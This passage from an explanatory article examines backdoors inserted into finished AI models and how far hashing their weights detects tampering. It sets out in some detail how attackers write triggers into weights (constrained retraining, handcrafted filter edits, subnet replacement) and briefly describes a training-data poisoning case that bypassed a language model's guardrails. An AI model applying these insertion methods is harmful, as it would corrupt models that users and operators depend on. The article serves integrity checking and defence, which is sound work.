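# Backdoors inserted into a finished AI model, and whether hashing its parameters detects them

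## What a backdoor is and where a finished model can be altered

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or object chosen in advance. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. Most research on backdoors concerns attackers who corrupt the data from which a model learns. An attacker can also change the finished model, which is called post-training insertion. The attacker might alter the file on a server, the copy on a user's disk, or the numbers in a computer's memory while the model runs. A common proposal for detecting such changes is to compute a hash of the model (a short digest that changes when the model changes) and compare it with the hash of the original. How useful the comparison is depends on where the model is altered and who alters it.

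### Weights, triggers and two measurements

A model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses those numbers to produce answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and malware scanners look for it. A backdoor in the weights consists only of altered numbers, so there are no malicious instructions for a scanner to find.

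The weights, or parameters, determine what a trained model computes. In a simple neural network each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced and calculates

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's own parameters, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) does not depend on the parameters' values. A road-sign classifier stores everything it has learned about stop signs in those values, so changing them makes the same program give different answers.

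Road signs are also the standard illustration of a backdoor, which comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The network in the paper detected signs in images from a car-mounted camera and classified them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

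Those percentages are the two measures by which the field judges a backdoor. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a set of test images:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\text{tgt}}]$$

The model $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and the image $x$ has the correct label $y$. Adding the trigger $\tau$ to $x$ gives $T(x;\tau)$, which the attacker wants the model to label $y_{\text{tgt}}$.

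An attack success rate needs a baseline, because a sticker can also cause errors in a network without a backdoor. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues aimed to make the yellow square produce any wrong label. The square lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% in the network without a backdoor, while the backdoored network's accuracy with the square was 1.3%.

The attacker needs to preserve accuracy on clean inputs because a buyer will probably test the model before accepting it. A loss of 0.7 percentage points passes most tests, but in the stop-sign experiment that average hid a drop from 88.3% to 82.9% on clean speed-limit signs and a rise on warning signs. A buyer who tested each class separately, with an honest network for comparison, might have become suspicious. In the *Machine Learning Attack Series* on the blog Embrace The Red, a security researcher trained a cruder backdoor, triggered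 by a purple dot, into a classifier of husky photographs without using the original training images. Accuracy fell from the mid-80s to 71%, which anyone rerunning the usual tests would notice.

### Poisoned data and altered models

Gu and colleagues created their backdoor by poisoning the training data with copies of sign images that had the yellow square pasted on and a false label. Training then produced parameters that fitted both the true and the false examples. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that poisoning remains the most common method in the research literature, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They note that an attacker who can write to the weights directly can skip the poisoning.

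Someone who poisons public data needs no access to the developer but, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe in *AI Integrity*, cannot control whether the poisoned text or images survive filtering or influence the model as intended. Someone who alters a finished model needs write access to a copy of it, but may be able to test the result before anyone else uses it. An attacker can also combine the two routes by training a poisoned version elsewhere and substituting it for the legitimate model, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. This leaves the owner's own data and training run clean.

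An audit of the training data misses a later alteration because the altered values never came from that data. An inspection before release also misses any change made to a copy afterwards. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, add that experts usually train models in well-secured environments, whereas the finished models often run on the devices of people without that expertise. Repeating the inspection later may not help either. When Qi and colleagues tested existing backdoor defences on models they had altered, many of the defences failed.

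Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about direct editing of weights. They argue that setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and that adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above the values the developer logged during training. This argument seems right for crude sabotage inside a company that keeps such logs. It is much weaker for an edit designed to preserve accuracy on clean inputs, and a customer who downloads a model may have no logs to consult. Banerjee and Aarne do consider model swaps a serious concern, and they propose checksums of the weights as a defence, with signed checkpoints and verification at each stage of development.

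### From the end of training to an answer

Suppose a company trains the sign classifier and supplies it to makers of car cameras. When training ends, a program exports the weights from the training machines into a file. The company uploads the file to a hosting service, and a camera maker downloads it to a disk. When the camera's software starts, it reads the file into working memory. If a graphics processor or similar chip does the arithmetic, the software also copies the weights into that chip's memory, and the chip uses them to compute an answer from the pixels of an image.

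| Stage | Who could alter the weights | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An employee, or an intruder using an employee's credentials | Write access to the release files or the export program |
| Upload | Someone with the publisher's account, or on an unprotected connection | A stolen password or key, or control of the network link |
| Hosting | The host's staff, an intruder, another customer of a badly isolated platform | Write access to the host's storage |
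| Download | Someone who controls the connection or the page that links to the file | Ability to replace traffic or edit the link |
| Disk | Malware, or another user of the machine | Permission to write to the model file |
| Working memory | Malware, or a stranger's program on the same hardware | Control over the running program, or memory chips prone to bit flips |
| Processor memory | Malware, possibly a program sharing the processor | Control over the program or driver, or a similar hardware weakness |

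The hosting and downloading of finished models have had weak points for years. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, with 39 models. Most weights were stored on outside servers. An attacker could break into such a server, replace a file as it travelled over an unencrypted connection, or edit the repository's wiki to link to a backdoored model and give a hash that matched it. One model's published hash did not match its download, probably because its author had forgotten to update the hash. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries had no hash.

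Hosting has since moved to large commercial platforms, which have also had security flaws. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to customers' private AI files on a platform run by the software company SAP, and to public and private models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing service. The researchers were only looking for flaws, but Reese and colleagues judge that such misconfigurations would let an attacker begin modifying models.

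A camera maker would not reliably remove a backdoor by adapting the downloaded model to local signs. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US network on Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. A network adapted from a US model without a backdoor scored 72.7% on clean images and 70.2% on images with the trigger, so the inherited backdoor caused most of the first network's drop in accuracy.

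A running program uses a copy of the model's weights in memory, separate from the file on disk. In the Embrace The Red post, overwriting the husky model's file took effect only after the web server was restarted, because the running program kept using the weights it had already loaded. In *Subnet Replacement*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tampered with the weights of a model on their laboratory server, once while the program was loading them and once after it had finished. Neither method requires a change to the stored file, so hashing that file can miss both.

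### Three attackers

Qi, Xie and colleagues put the attacker's task in a single formula. Given original weights $w$, the attacker looks for new weights $\hat{w}$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log f(y \mid x, \hat{w}) + \alpha \log f(\hat{y} \mid T(x), \hat{w})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(w, \hat{w}) \leq \epsilon$$

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second rewards the attacker's chosen answer $\hat{y}$ on inputs with the trigger, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. $D$ counts the weights that differ from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum number of weights the attacker can change. Attackers differ mainly in $\epsilon$ and in how much they know about $w$. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weight values, while a grey-box attacker knows only the architecture.

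**The interceptor** changes the file at a host or on its way to the user. This attacker can change any number of weights or replace the whole model. Holding the file also gives them white-box access, so they can run the model, work out how each weight affects its answers, and measure both clean accuracy and attack success rate before passing it on. A file altered at a host reaches everyone who downloads it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, for instance with a coding model that slips subtle flaws into government software. They rate criminal groups as unlikely to do so because ransomware and theft pay better. Their ranking covers the most advanced models and mostly concerns attacks through training data, so it applies only loosely here. Inserting a backdoor by editing weights may now require less skill. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*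 (2026) reports that general-purpose language models can insert targeted backdoors into another network this way, largely without harming clean performance.

**Malware on the user's machine** can write to the model file or to the running program's memory, depending on its permissions. Qi, Xie and colleagues argue that such malware can easily read or overwrite some weights, but is much less likely to manage the long calculations on the victim's machine that white-box methods require. They therefore designed subnet replacement, a grey-box attack that overwrites a narrow slice of the network with a ready-made trigger detector. The same slice works on any model of that architecture, whatever its weights. This matters most for private or individually adapted models, because if the victim runs an unmodified public model, the malware's author can download the same weights and do the white-box calculations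 on their own machine. The attacker wants lasting, unobtrusive control over some decision the model makes, such as whom a face-recognition system admits. Checking the file's integrity would hinder the simplest version of the attack, direct overwriting, but Qi and colleagues remark that practitioners seldom take even that precaution seriously.

**A stranger's program on shared hardware** can make the fewest changes. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one physical machine, and the operating system keeps each program out of the others' files and memory. But a program can sometimes flip a bit in a memory cell by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The attacker therefore has to know which changes matter, and the earlier weight-editing attacks that Qi, Xie and colleagues reviewed all took a white-box approach to choosing them. Abbasi and colleagues cite ONEFLIP, a 2025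 attack that implants a backdoor by altering a single bit. Since the attacker's program must first land on the same machine as the victim's, the attacker would naturally target one particular service.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Nearly all the evidence for these attacks comes from researchers attacking their own models in the laboratory, including the work on weight-editing in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (November 2026). In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that most publicly disclosed cases were academic proofs of concept or fairly simple attempts, and that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They had also run the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Criminals already upload model files containing malicious code, but that is a different threat.

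Banerjee and Aarne state that attacks on AI integrity are already happening in the wild. In their example, from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. This attack poisoned the training data but did not alter the finished weights, so it is compatible with what Reese and colleagues report.

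The lack of confirmed cases is probably not very reassuring. A good backdoor produces no symptoms until someone uses the trigger, and few people are looking for one. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a workflow in which a downloaded language model goes into service, with access to outside tools, without anyone necessarily screening its weights. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights loses much of its power on large, complex models, so a clean result is least informative for the models that now matter most.

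## What a hash of the parameters proves

Comparing hashes only tests whether a model's parameters have changed, so it doesn't require recognising a backdoor among billions of numbers. A hash function calculates a short string of bits, called the digest, from a file. SHA-256, a common choice for checking downloads, always produces a 256-bit digest, written as 64 letters and digits. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), in which the US standards agency NIST defines SHA-256, allows any input shorter than $2^{64}$ bits. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about $2^{40}$ bits, well under this limit.

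Changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest, and nobody can predict which ones without computing the new digest. The digest of a slightly altered model therefore looks no more like the original than an unrelated file's does. This matters because a backdoor can be a single-bit edit, as in ONEFLIP. But a mismatch doesn't show how much changed or whether the change is harmful.

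### Collisions and second preimages

There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. Comparing digests works only if nobody can find such files. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) distinguishes two relevant properties of a hash function $H$. Collision resistance means that it is infeasible to find any two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ for which $H(x) = H(x')$. Second-preimage resistance means that it is infeasible to find a different input $x'$ with the same digest as an input $x$ fixed in advance.

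An interceptor has to defeat the hash function's second-preimage resistance, because the backdoored file must have the same digest as the publisher's existing model. A dishonest publisher needs only a collision, because it creates both files. It could prepare a clean model and a backdoored one with the same digest, give the clean one to an inspector, and ship the other to customers. Customers who compared their copy's digest with the inspector's would find a match.

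Dang puts the work of finding a SHA-256 collision at about $2^{128}$ attempts, against up to $2^{256}$ for a second preimage. Collisions are easier because $N$ files form roughly $N^2/2$ pairs, and any matching pair will do. The second figure falls somewhat for long files. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives the strength in bits as

$$256 - \log_2\left(\frac{\text{length of the file in bits}}{512}\right)$$

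For a 140 GB model this comes to about 225 bits. Both $2^{225}$ and $2^{128}$ attempts are far beyond any computer.

The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 no longer resist collisions. Cryptographers have been able to produce MD5 collisions since the mid-2000s, and researchers produced the first practical SHA-1 collision in 2017 using a large cluster of graphics processors. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) describes a stronger attack that its authors carried out, in which the attacker picks any two beginnings and calculates continuations that make the digests equal. The two beginnings could in principle be a file of clean weights and a file of backdoored weights. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

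Even with SHA-1, an interceptor cannot feasibly replace an honestly made file with a different one that has the same hash. By NIST's formula, finding such a second preimage for a 140 GB file would take about $2^{129}$ attempts. But a user who sees a match usually cannot tell whether everyone who helped make the release was honest, and so has little reason to accept a SHA-1 or MD5 digest when SHA-256 is available.

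SHA-256 looks safe, although attacks on weakened versions have improved quickly in 2026. The full function processes each 512-bit block in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure progress by how many steps they can attack. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the record for practical collisions from 31 steps to 35. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), brought 36 steps within practical reach and described an attack on 38 steps that would take $2^{104.3}$ operations. The method did not work on 39 steps of SHA-256. Attacks that start from a digest and look for any input that produces it reach 47 steps in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), but they remain theoretical.

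In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that tests of their unreleased models had uncovered weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on, but they have not named the affected algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla understands the findings to involve at least one widely used public-key system. Public-key systems produce signatures, so the news is more worrying for a digest's signature than for the digest itself.

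### Making the comparison

Someone with a model known to be right runs the hash function over it and stores the result, the reference digest, where an attacker cannot change it. Later, a user runs the same function over another copy and compares the two digests. A mismatch means the copies differ. If the digests match, the copies are identical, bit for bit, unless someone has broken the hash function.

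The user has to compare the whole hash. People often check only the first few characters, but eight hexadecimal characters carry only 32 bits. An attacker could find a backdoored file that matches those eight by trying about four billion harmless variations, which a computer can easily do. Dang makes the same point about deliberately shortened digests, noting that cutting SHA-256 to 96 bits reduces its collision resistance from 128 bits to 48.

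The simplest option is to hash the model file exactly as stored on disk. The hash then covers the weights and everything else in the file, such as layer names and the publisher's notes. It can also be checked before any program opens the file, which is valuable because a model file can carry ordinary malware. But saving the same weights again with a newer version of the software may rearrange the file and change its hash.

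The other option is to hash the tensors, the tables of numbers that hold each layer's weights. A program goes through the tensors in a fixed order, such as alphabetically by name, and feeds their contents to the hash function. Everyone has to use the same order, or identical models will give different digests. The program should also include each tensor's name, shape and number format. Otherwise someone could relabel two tensors of the same size, or have the software read the same bits as a different kind of number, without changing the digest. Converting the model to another file format doesn't change a tensor digest as long as the values stay exactly the same, and a program can compute the digest from weights already in memory. However, the digest doesn't cover the rest of the file.

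### Models in many parts

A single SHA-256 digest has two practical disadvantages for a large model. The function needs the result from each block to process the next, so a computer cannot split the work among its processors. And if the digest doesn't match, the user can't tell which part of the 140 GB is different.

A hash tree solves both problems. Berghoff (2020) uses one in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* to record how a network was trained, and the same structure works for the finished weights. Suppose a publisher splits a 140 GB model into 1,024 parts of about 137 MB and hashes each. Separate processors can hash the parts at the same time. The publisher then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512 new digests, and repeats this until one root digest remains.

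To check one part, a user does not need the others. The user hashes the part to get $a_0$, then combines it with the neighbouring digest $b_0$ and continues upwards:

$$a_1 = H(a_0 \,|\, b_0), \quad a_2 = H(a_1 \,|\, b_1), \quad \ldots$$

The vertical bar joins two digests end to end. If the neighbour is on the left, its digest goes first. After ten such steps the result should equal the root. If a check of the whole model fails, the user can work down from the root of the publisher's tree, following the branch whose digest differs at each level, and reach an altered part in ten steps. Berghoff insists that the publisher sign the root, because an attacker who can replace the root can replace the whole tree.

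Checking only a random sample of the parts would be cheaper but is a poor defence against backdoors. Berghoff works out the risk for an inspector who checks $v$ of $m$ stages of a training run when an attacker has falsified $a$ of them. The attacker escapes with a probability of about

$$e^{-av/m}$$

The same formula applies to parts of a model. If a backdoor fits into one of the 1,024 parts, checking 32 of them would miss it about 97% of the time. Narrow edits such as subnet replacement might well fit into a few parts, so the user has to hash every part.

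### Seventy seconds or seven minutes

Hashing all of a model's parameters takes little time. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 GB, which can be hashed in 70 seconds at an assumed speed of 2 GB per second.

Real speeds vary with the function and the processor. The encyclopedia article *Secure Hash Algorithms* lists a measured speed of 8.59 clock cycles per byte for SHA3-256, a newer function that NIST has also approved. At that speed, one 3 GHz processor core would hash about 350 MB per second and need almost seven minutes for the model. To reach 2 GB per second, the same core would have to hash each byte in 1.5 cycles, which is realistic for SHA-256 on processors with built-in instructions for it but optimistic on others. With a hash tree, sixteen cores could finish the SHA3-256 job in about 25 seconds if the disk could supply 5.6 GB per second, but on many machines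 the disk would be too slow.

A delay of this size is tolerable when a company installs a model or restarts a server. It is far too long to repeat before every answer, so checks on a running model have to use faster checksums or cover a small portion of the weights at a time.

### Changes that are not attacks

Many mismatches have innocent causes. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on new data, changes its weights, often all of them. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four shrinks the 140 GB model to about 35 GB and produces a completely different digest. Converting a model to another file format changes the file's digest even when every weight keeps its value.

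The publisher's digest therefore can't verify a copy that someone else has quantized or fine-tuned. Whoever made the new version has to publish a new reference digest, and users then have to trust that person as well as the original publisher. An attacker can exploit this, because a user who expects a mismatch has no reason to investigate one.

Sometimes a modified model can be checked by repeating the modification. Berghoff proposes that a second party rerun the training from recorded data and settings and see whether the same network results. Rerunning the training of a large model is very expensive, as Berghoff acknowledges, but quantizing one again costs much less. A user could verify the original model, quantize it with the same software and settings, and compare the result with the downloaded version. This requires software that gives exactly the same output every time, which is easier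 to achieve for quantization than for fine-tuning, where small differences in the order of the arithmetic can alter the final weights.

### Hiding the digest in the weights

A digest that the publisher stores separately can get lost or go out of date, as happened to the Caffe model with the wrong hash. In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2020) store the digest in the model's weights instead. Writing it there changes the weights and therefore their digest, so they use a watermark that the recipient can remove completely. The recipient extracts the stored digest, restores the original weights, hashes them, and compares the two digests.

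The program embeds data in weights from the channels that seem to matter least to the network's output. It takes two digits after the first significant one in each weight, so that changing them barely changes the weight, and turns them into a whole number. It then counts how often each number occurs. Suppose 130 is the most common and 140 never occurs. The program adds 1 to every number from 131 to 139, which leaves 131 free. Each 130 can now store one bit. The program leaves it unchanged to store a 0 and raises it to 131 to store a 1. The recipient reads the bits from the sequence of 130s and 131s, then restores the original numbers by turning the 131s back into 130s and subtracting 1 from every number from 132 to 140.

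In tests on five image classifiers, Guan and colleagues embedded between about 5,500 and 88,000 bits, far more than the 256 that a digest needs. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and they recovered every weight exactly. When they embedded a SHA-256 digest in ResNet152 and then altered or erased weights, the check detected the tampering every time.

Guan and colleagues conclude that their scheme is secure because SHA-256 is collision-resistant. That does not follow if the attacker knows how the scheme works. SHA-256 involves no secret, so someone who intercepts the model could remove the watermark, add a backdoor, hash the result and embed the new digest. Only a secret key can prevent this. Guan and colleagues do encrypt the embedded bits, but their security argument does not rely on the key. Later schemes give the key a larger role. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation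 for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) describes an embedding procedure that produces a secret key along with the marked model, and *DeepiSign-G* (2024) uses a key both to embed the digest and to retrieve it. The second paper tested its method against several kinds of tampering, including a backdoor in a text classifier.

When the same key is used for embedding and checking, anyone who can check a model can also forge one that passes. This may be acceptable for a company that monitors its own copies, but not for a model that thousands of strangers download. For public downloads, an ordinary digest with a public-key signature is simpler and safer.

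### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a small, legitimate change to a model should change its hash only slightly. The technique comes from searching for copies of images. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (Yang and Chen, 2025) applies it to image classifiers, mainly to catch people who pass off someone else's model as their own.

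Their method keeps the largest sixteenth of the weights, divides them into segments, and calculates two statistics for each: skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis, which reflects how many are extreme. It adds some facts about the architecture and converts everything into 484 bits. Two models count as related if the weighted share of differing bits is below 0.32. Among eight networks with different architectures, every pair was above the threshold, the closest at 0.35. Copies fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers stayed below it, as did copies with up to about 70% of their weights removed and new networks trained to imitate the originals.

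A method with these results is good at finding pirated models but bad at finding backdoors. If a network retrained on different pictures still counts as the same model, a network with a few altered weights almost certainly will too. Yang and Chen did not test backdoored models, but the problem does not depend on their particular statistics. The threshold limits how much a copy may differ, and a backdoor can change a model less than an honest update does. A match suggests that one model derives from another, though this is a little uncertain because none of the unrelated pairs in the comparison shared an architecture.

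Yang and Chen propose a separate hash for detecting tampering. It divides the weights into 100 or 450 blocks, averages each block, and feeds the average into a chaotic formula that turns tiny differences into large ones. When the researchers added random noise to between 10% and 50% of the parameters, the method identified more than 99% of the altered blocks. But an attacker, who can choose the edits, could evade it by raising one weight and lowering another in the same block by the same amount. The average would stay the same, leaving the formula no difference to amplify. The method did much better than a version without the chaotic formula, but the researchers did not compare it with a SHA-256 digest of each block, which would detect any change and locate it just as precisely.

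### Four conditions for relying on a match

A matching SHA-256 digest shows that two sequences of bytes are identical. The user wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the model producing the answers, and a matching digest shows that nobody has only if four conditions hold.

1. **The reference digest is authentic and came from a clean model.** An interceptor who can edit the page that carries the digest can replace it together with the file. A signature on the digest makes that much harder. It does not help if the model already had a backdoor when the publisher hashed it. The road-sign network that learned to misread yellow squares would match its own digest perfectly, and so would every copy.

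2. **The digest covers everything that shapes the model's behaviour.** The answers also depend on code, settings and, in a language model, a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. An attacker who alters one of these can change the answers without touching a weight. A manifest, which lists every file in a release with its digest, extends the check to the other files.

3. **The bytes that the user checks are the bytes that the program uses.** Typically one program reads the file to hash it, and another reads it again to run the model. Malware can supply different weights at the second reading, which is called load-time substitution. If it controls the machine, it can also interfere with the hashing program and make it report a match. Hashing the weights during loading, from the same copy that the model will use, removes the gap between the two readings but not the second danger.

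4. **Nothing changes afterwards.** A server may keep a model in memory for weeks after loading it, which gives malware or bit flips plenty of time to alter the weights there. Hashing the file on the disk again would still give a match. Hashing the weights in memory would reveal the change, but only if the change was still there when the check reached it.

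## Writing a backdoor into the stored weights of an image classifier

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published three ways to write a backdoor into the weights of a finished image classifier. Retraining the model while keeping changes to its weights small requires the weights and the training data. Setting weights by hand requires the weights and a few dozen images. Subnet replacement requires only the architecture and some unlabelled images. Later attacks use similar ideas, and some need no images.

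### Retraining within a small limit

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, consider an attacker who has downloaded a model $M$ and also has the data on which its owner trained it. The attacker adds the trigger to a copy of every training image and continues the training on clean and triggered images together. The new model $M'$ should make the following loss as small as possible:

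$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases} C(M'(x),\, y_T) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ \lambda\, C(M'(x),\, M(x)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as a prediction moves away from the desired answer, $y_T$ is the attacker's chosen label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The new model learns to reproduce the original model's predictions on clean images, including its mistakes, instead of the true labels. Comparing the two models' answers on clean images should therefore reveal few differences.

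After each training step, the program pulls back any weight that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. This limits how far each weight can move, but not how many weights can move.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a black square of 5 by 5 pixels in the lower right corner, and the target class was "dog". Before the attack, a ResNet-56 network classified 93.27% of clean images correctly. With the limit $\epsilon$ set to 0.005, its clean accuracy was 91.95% and the attack success rate was 99.92%. With a tighter limit of 0.002, both were lower, at 89.34% and 75.39%. In the smaller ResNet-20, the attack success rate at 0.002 was 18%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

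### Setting the weights by hand

Most image classifiers of that period were convolutional networks. Their layers contain filters, which are small grids of weights that the program slides across the image. Each filter outputs a channel, which is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The last few layers combine the channels into a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

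Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edit these filters directly. Their method relies on a trained network having spare filters and neurons, which can be changed with little effect on accuracy. In their tests, altering any one of about 90% of the filters reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The attacker finds the spare ones by switching off filters and neurons one at a time and measuring accuracy on a small set of images.

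A filter responds most strongly to the pattern it contains, so the attacker replaces one to three filters in the first layer with copies of the trigger. The attacker then runs some clean and triggered images through the network and uses the difference between their outputs as the pattern for the next layer's filters. In the final layers, the attacker picks the 3–10% of neurons that react most to the trigger and strengthens their incoming weights until the neurons' outputs for clean and triggered images overlap by less than 1%. Finally, the attacker strengthens the links from these neurons to the target class.

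The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on four sets of images, including handwritten digits and faces, and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The attacker needed only 50 to 250 images. On CIFAR-10, 50 images gave a 100% success rate, whereas poisoning the training data took at least 1,000 for a comparable result. The attack took a few minutes for simple networks and an hour for a face recogniser.

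Hong and colleagues also designed the edit to survive fine-tuning. They adjusted the altered neurons to output almost nothing on clean images, so that training on clean images barely changes the weights feeding into those neurons. Five further rounds of training reduced the attack success rate by about 11% at most.

In the main scenario that Hong and colleagues consider, the attacker is a company that the victim has hired to train the model. No clean file ever existed, so there is no clean digest to compare with. They doubt that any tool could find every possible backdoor in such a network, just as no tool finds every one in a compiled program. They suggest that the trainer should supply a cryptographic proof that it followed an agreed training procedure, but concede that this was not yet practical. The same edits work on a public model that someone downloads, alters and republishes, but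 in that case the original publisher can provide a digest of the clean version.

### Replacing one channel

To hand-edit a network, the attacker must study its particular weights. Subnet replacement, the grey-box attack by Qi and colleagues, avoids this by putting a ready-made detector into the network. The attacker first builds a tiny network with the same sequence of layers as the victim's but usually only one channel in each. It has a single output, $s(x)$, and the attacker trains it to produce about 0 on ordinary images and a large number $a$ on images with the trigger:

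$$\min_{\tilde{w}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ (s(x) - 0)^2 + \lambda\,(s(T(x)) - a)^2 \right]$$

The detector's weights are $\tilde{w}$, and $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. Qi and colleagues set $a$ to 20, while an earlier version of their work, *Subnet Replacement*, used 100. The formula does not include the victim's weights, so the attacker can finish the detector before gaining access to any victim's machine.

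The attacker then makes three changes to the victim's network:

1. In each layer, the detector's weights overwrite those of one channel.
2. Every weight that links this channel to the other channels becomes zero, in both directions. The rest of the network can no longer affect the detector, and the detector cannot disturb the rest.
3. The detector's output feeds into the score of the target class with a weight of 1, and into the other classes' scores with a weight of 0.

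Suppose a road-sign classifier is given an image of a clean stop sign and outputs scores of 8 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning". After the replacement, the detector outputs about 0 on this image, so the scores barely change and the classifier still outputs "stop". If someone sticks the trigger on the sign, the detector outputs 20, which raises the "speed limit" score to 22. The "stop" score is still about 8, so the classifier labels the sign "speed limit" with near certainty.

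An output of 7 would have been enough to change the answer, but aiming for 20 leaves a margin for images on which the correct class scores higher or the detector responds more weakly. If the detector mistakenly outputs 7 on a clean stop sign, that also changes the answer, and the owner may notice such errors. A mistaken output of 3 would not change the answer here, because it would raise the speed-limit score only to 5.

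### Why narrow networks lose more accuracy

For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues trained ten separate copies of each of four architectures and attacked all of them. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they took one published network of each architecture and attacked it ten times, choosing the channels to replace at random. The trigger was a small picture of a phoenix pasted into the image. The median results were:

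| Network | Images | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 points |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 points |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 points |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 points |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 points |

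On CIFAR-10, the unaltered networks classified about 10% of the triggered images as "bird", the target class, because a tenth of the test images show birds. The attack raised this share to nearly 100% in every network, so the networks differ mainly in how much accuracy they lose on images without the trigger.

One cause of the loss is the missing channel. Many layers of VGG-16 have 512 channels, so losing one removes 0.2% of the layer. MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, has layers with as few as 16 channels, where losing one removes 6%.

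The other cause is false alarms from the detector. A detector one channel wide has limited capacity, and some learn the task poorly. Qi and colleagues trained one for MobileNet-V2 whose outputs on clean and triggered images differed by less than 0.1, though they had aimed for a gap of 20. They made it usable by amplifying its output before adding it to the target class's score, which also enlarges the detector's mistakes on clean images.

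Some models lost much more accuracy than the median. Seven of the ten ResNet-110 networks lost less than eight points, but the other three fell from above 90% to 69%, 58% and 28%. An attacker who doesn't know the weights cannot tell in advance which networks will lose this much. The paper's introduction cites a loss of 0.02 points for VGG-16, which matches the best of the ten cases.

A nine-point loss of accuracy would show up in any routine test, but a loss of 0.24 points probably would not, because the ten unaltered VGG-16 networks ranged in accuracy from 93.25% to 94.00%. To notice the smaller loss, a tester would have to know that network's exact accuracy on the same images before it was altered.

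The attack may also need more data than its description suggests. Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker has few images compared with the victim's training set, but they trained the CIFAR-10 detectors on the whole training set and the ImageNet detectors on about 20,000 images. Their experiments don't show how few images would be enough.

### Triggers in front of a camera

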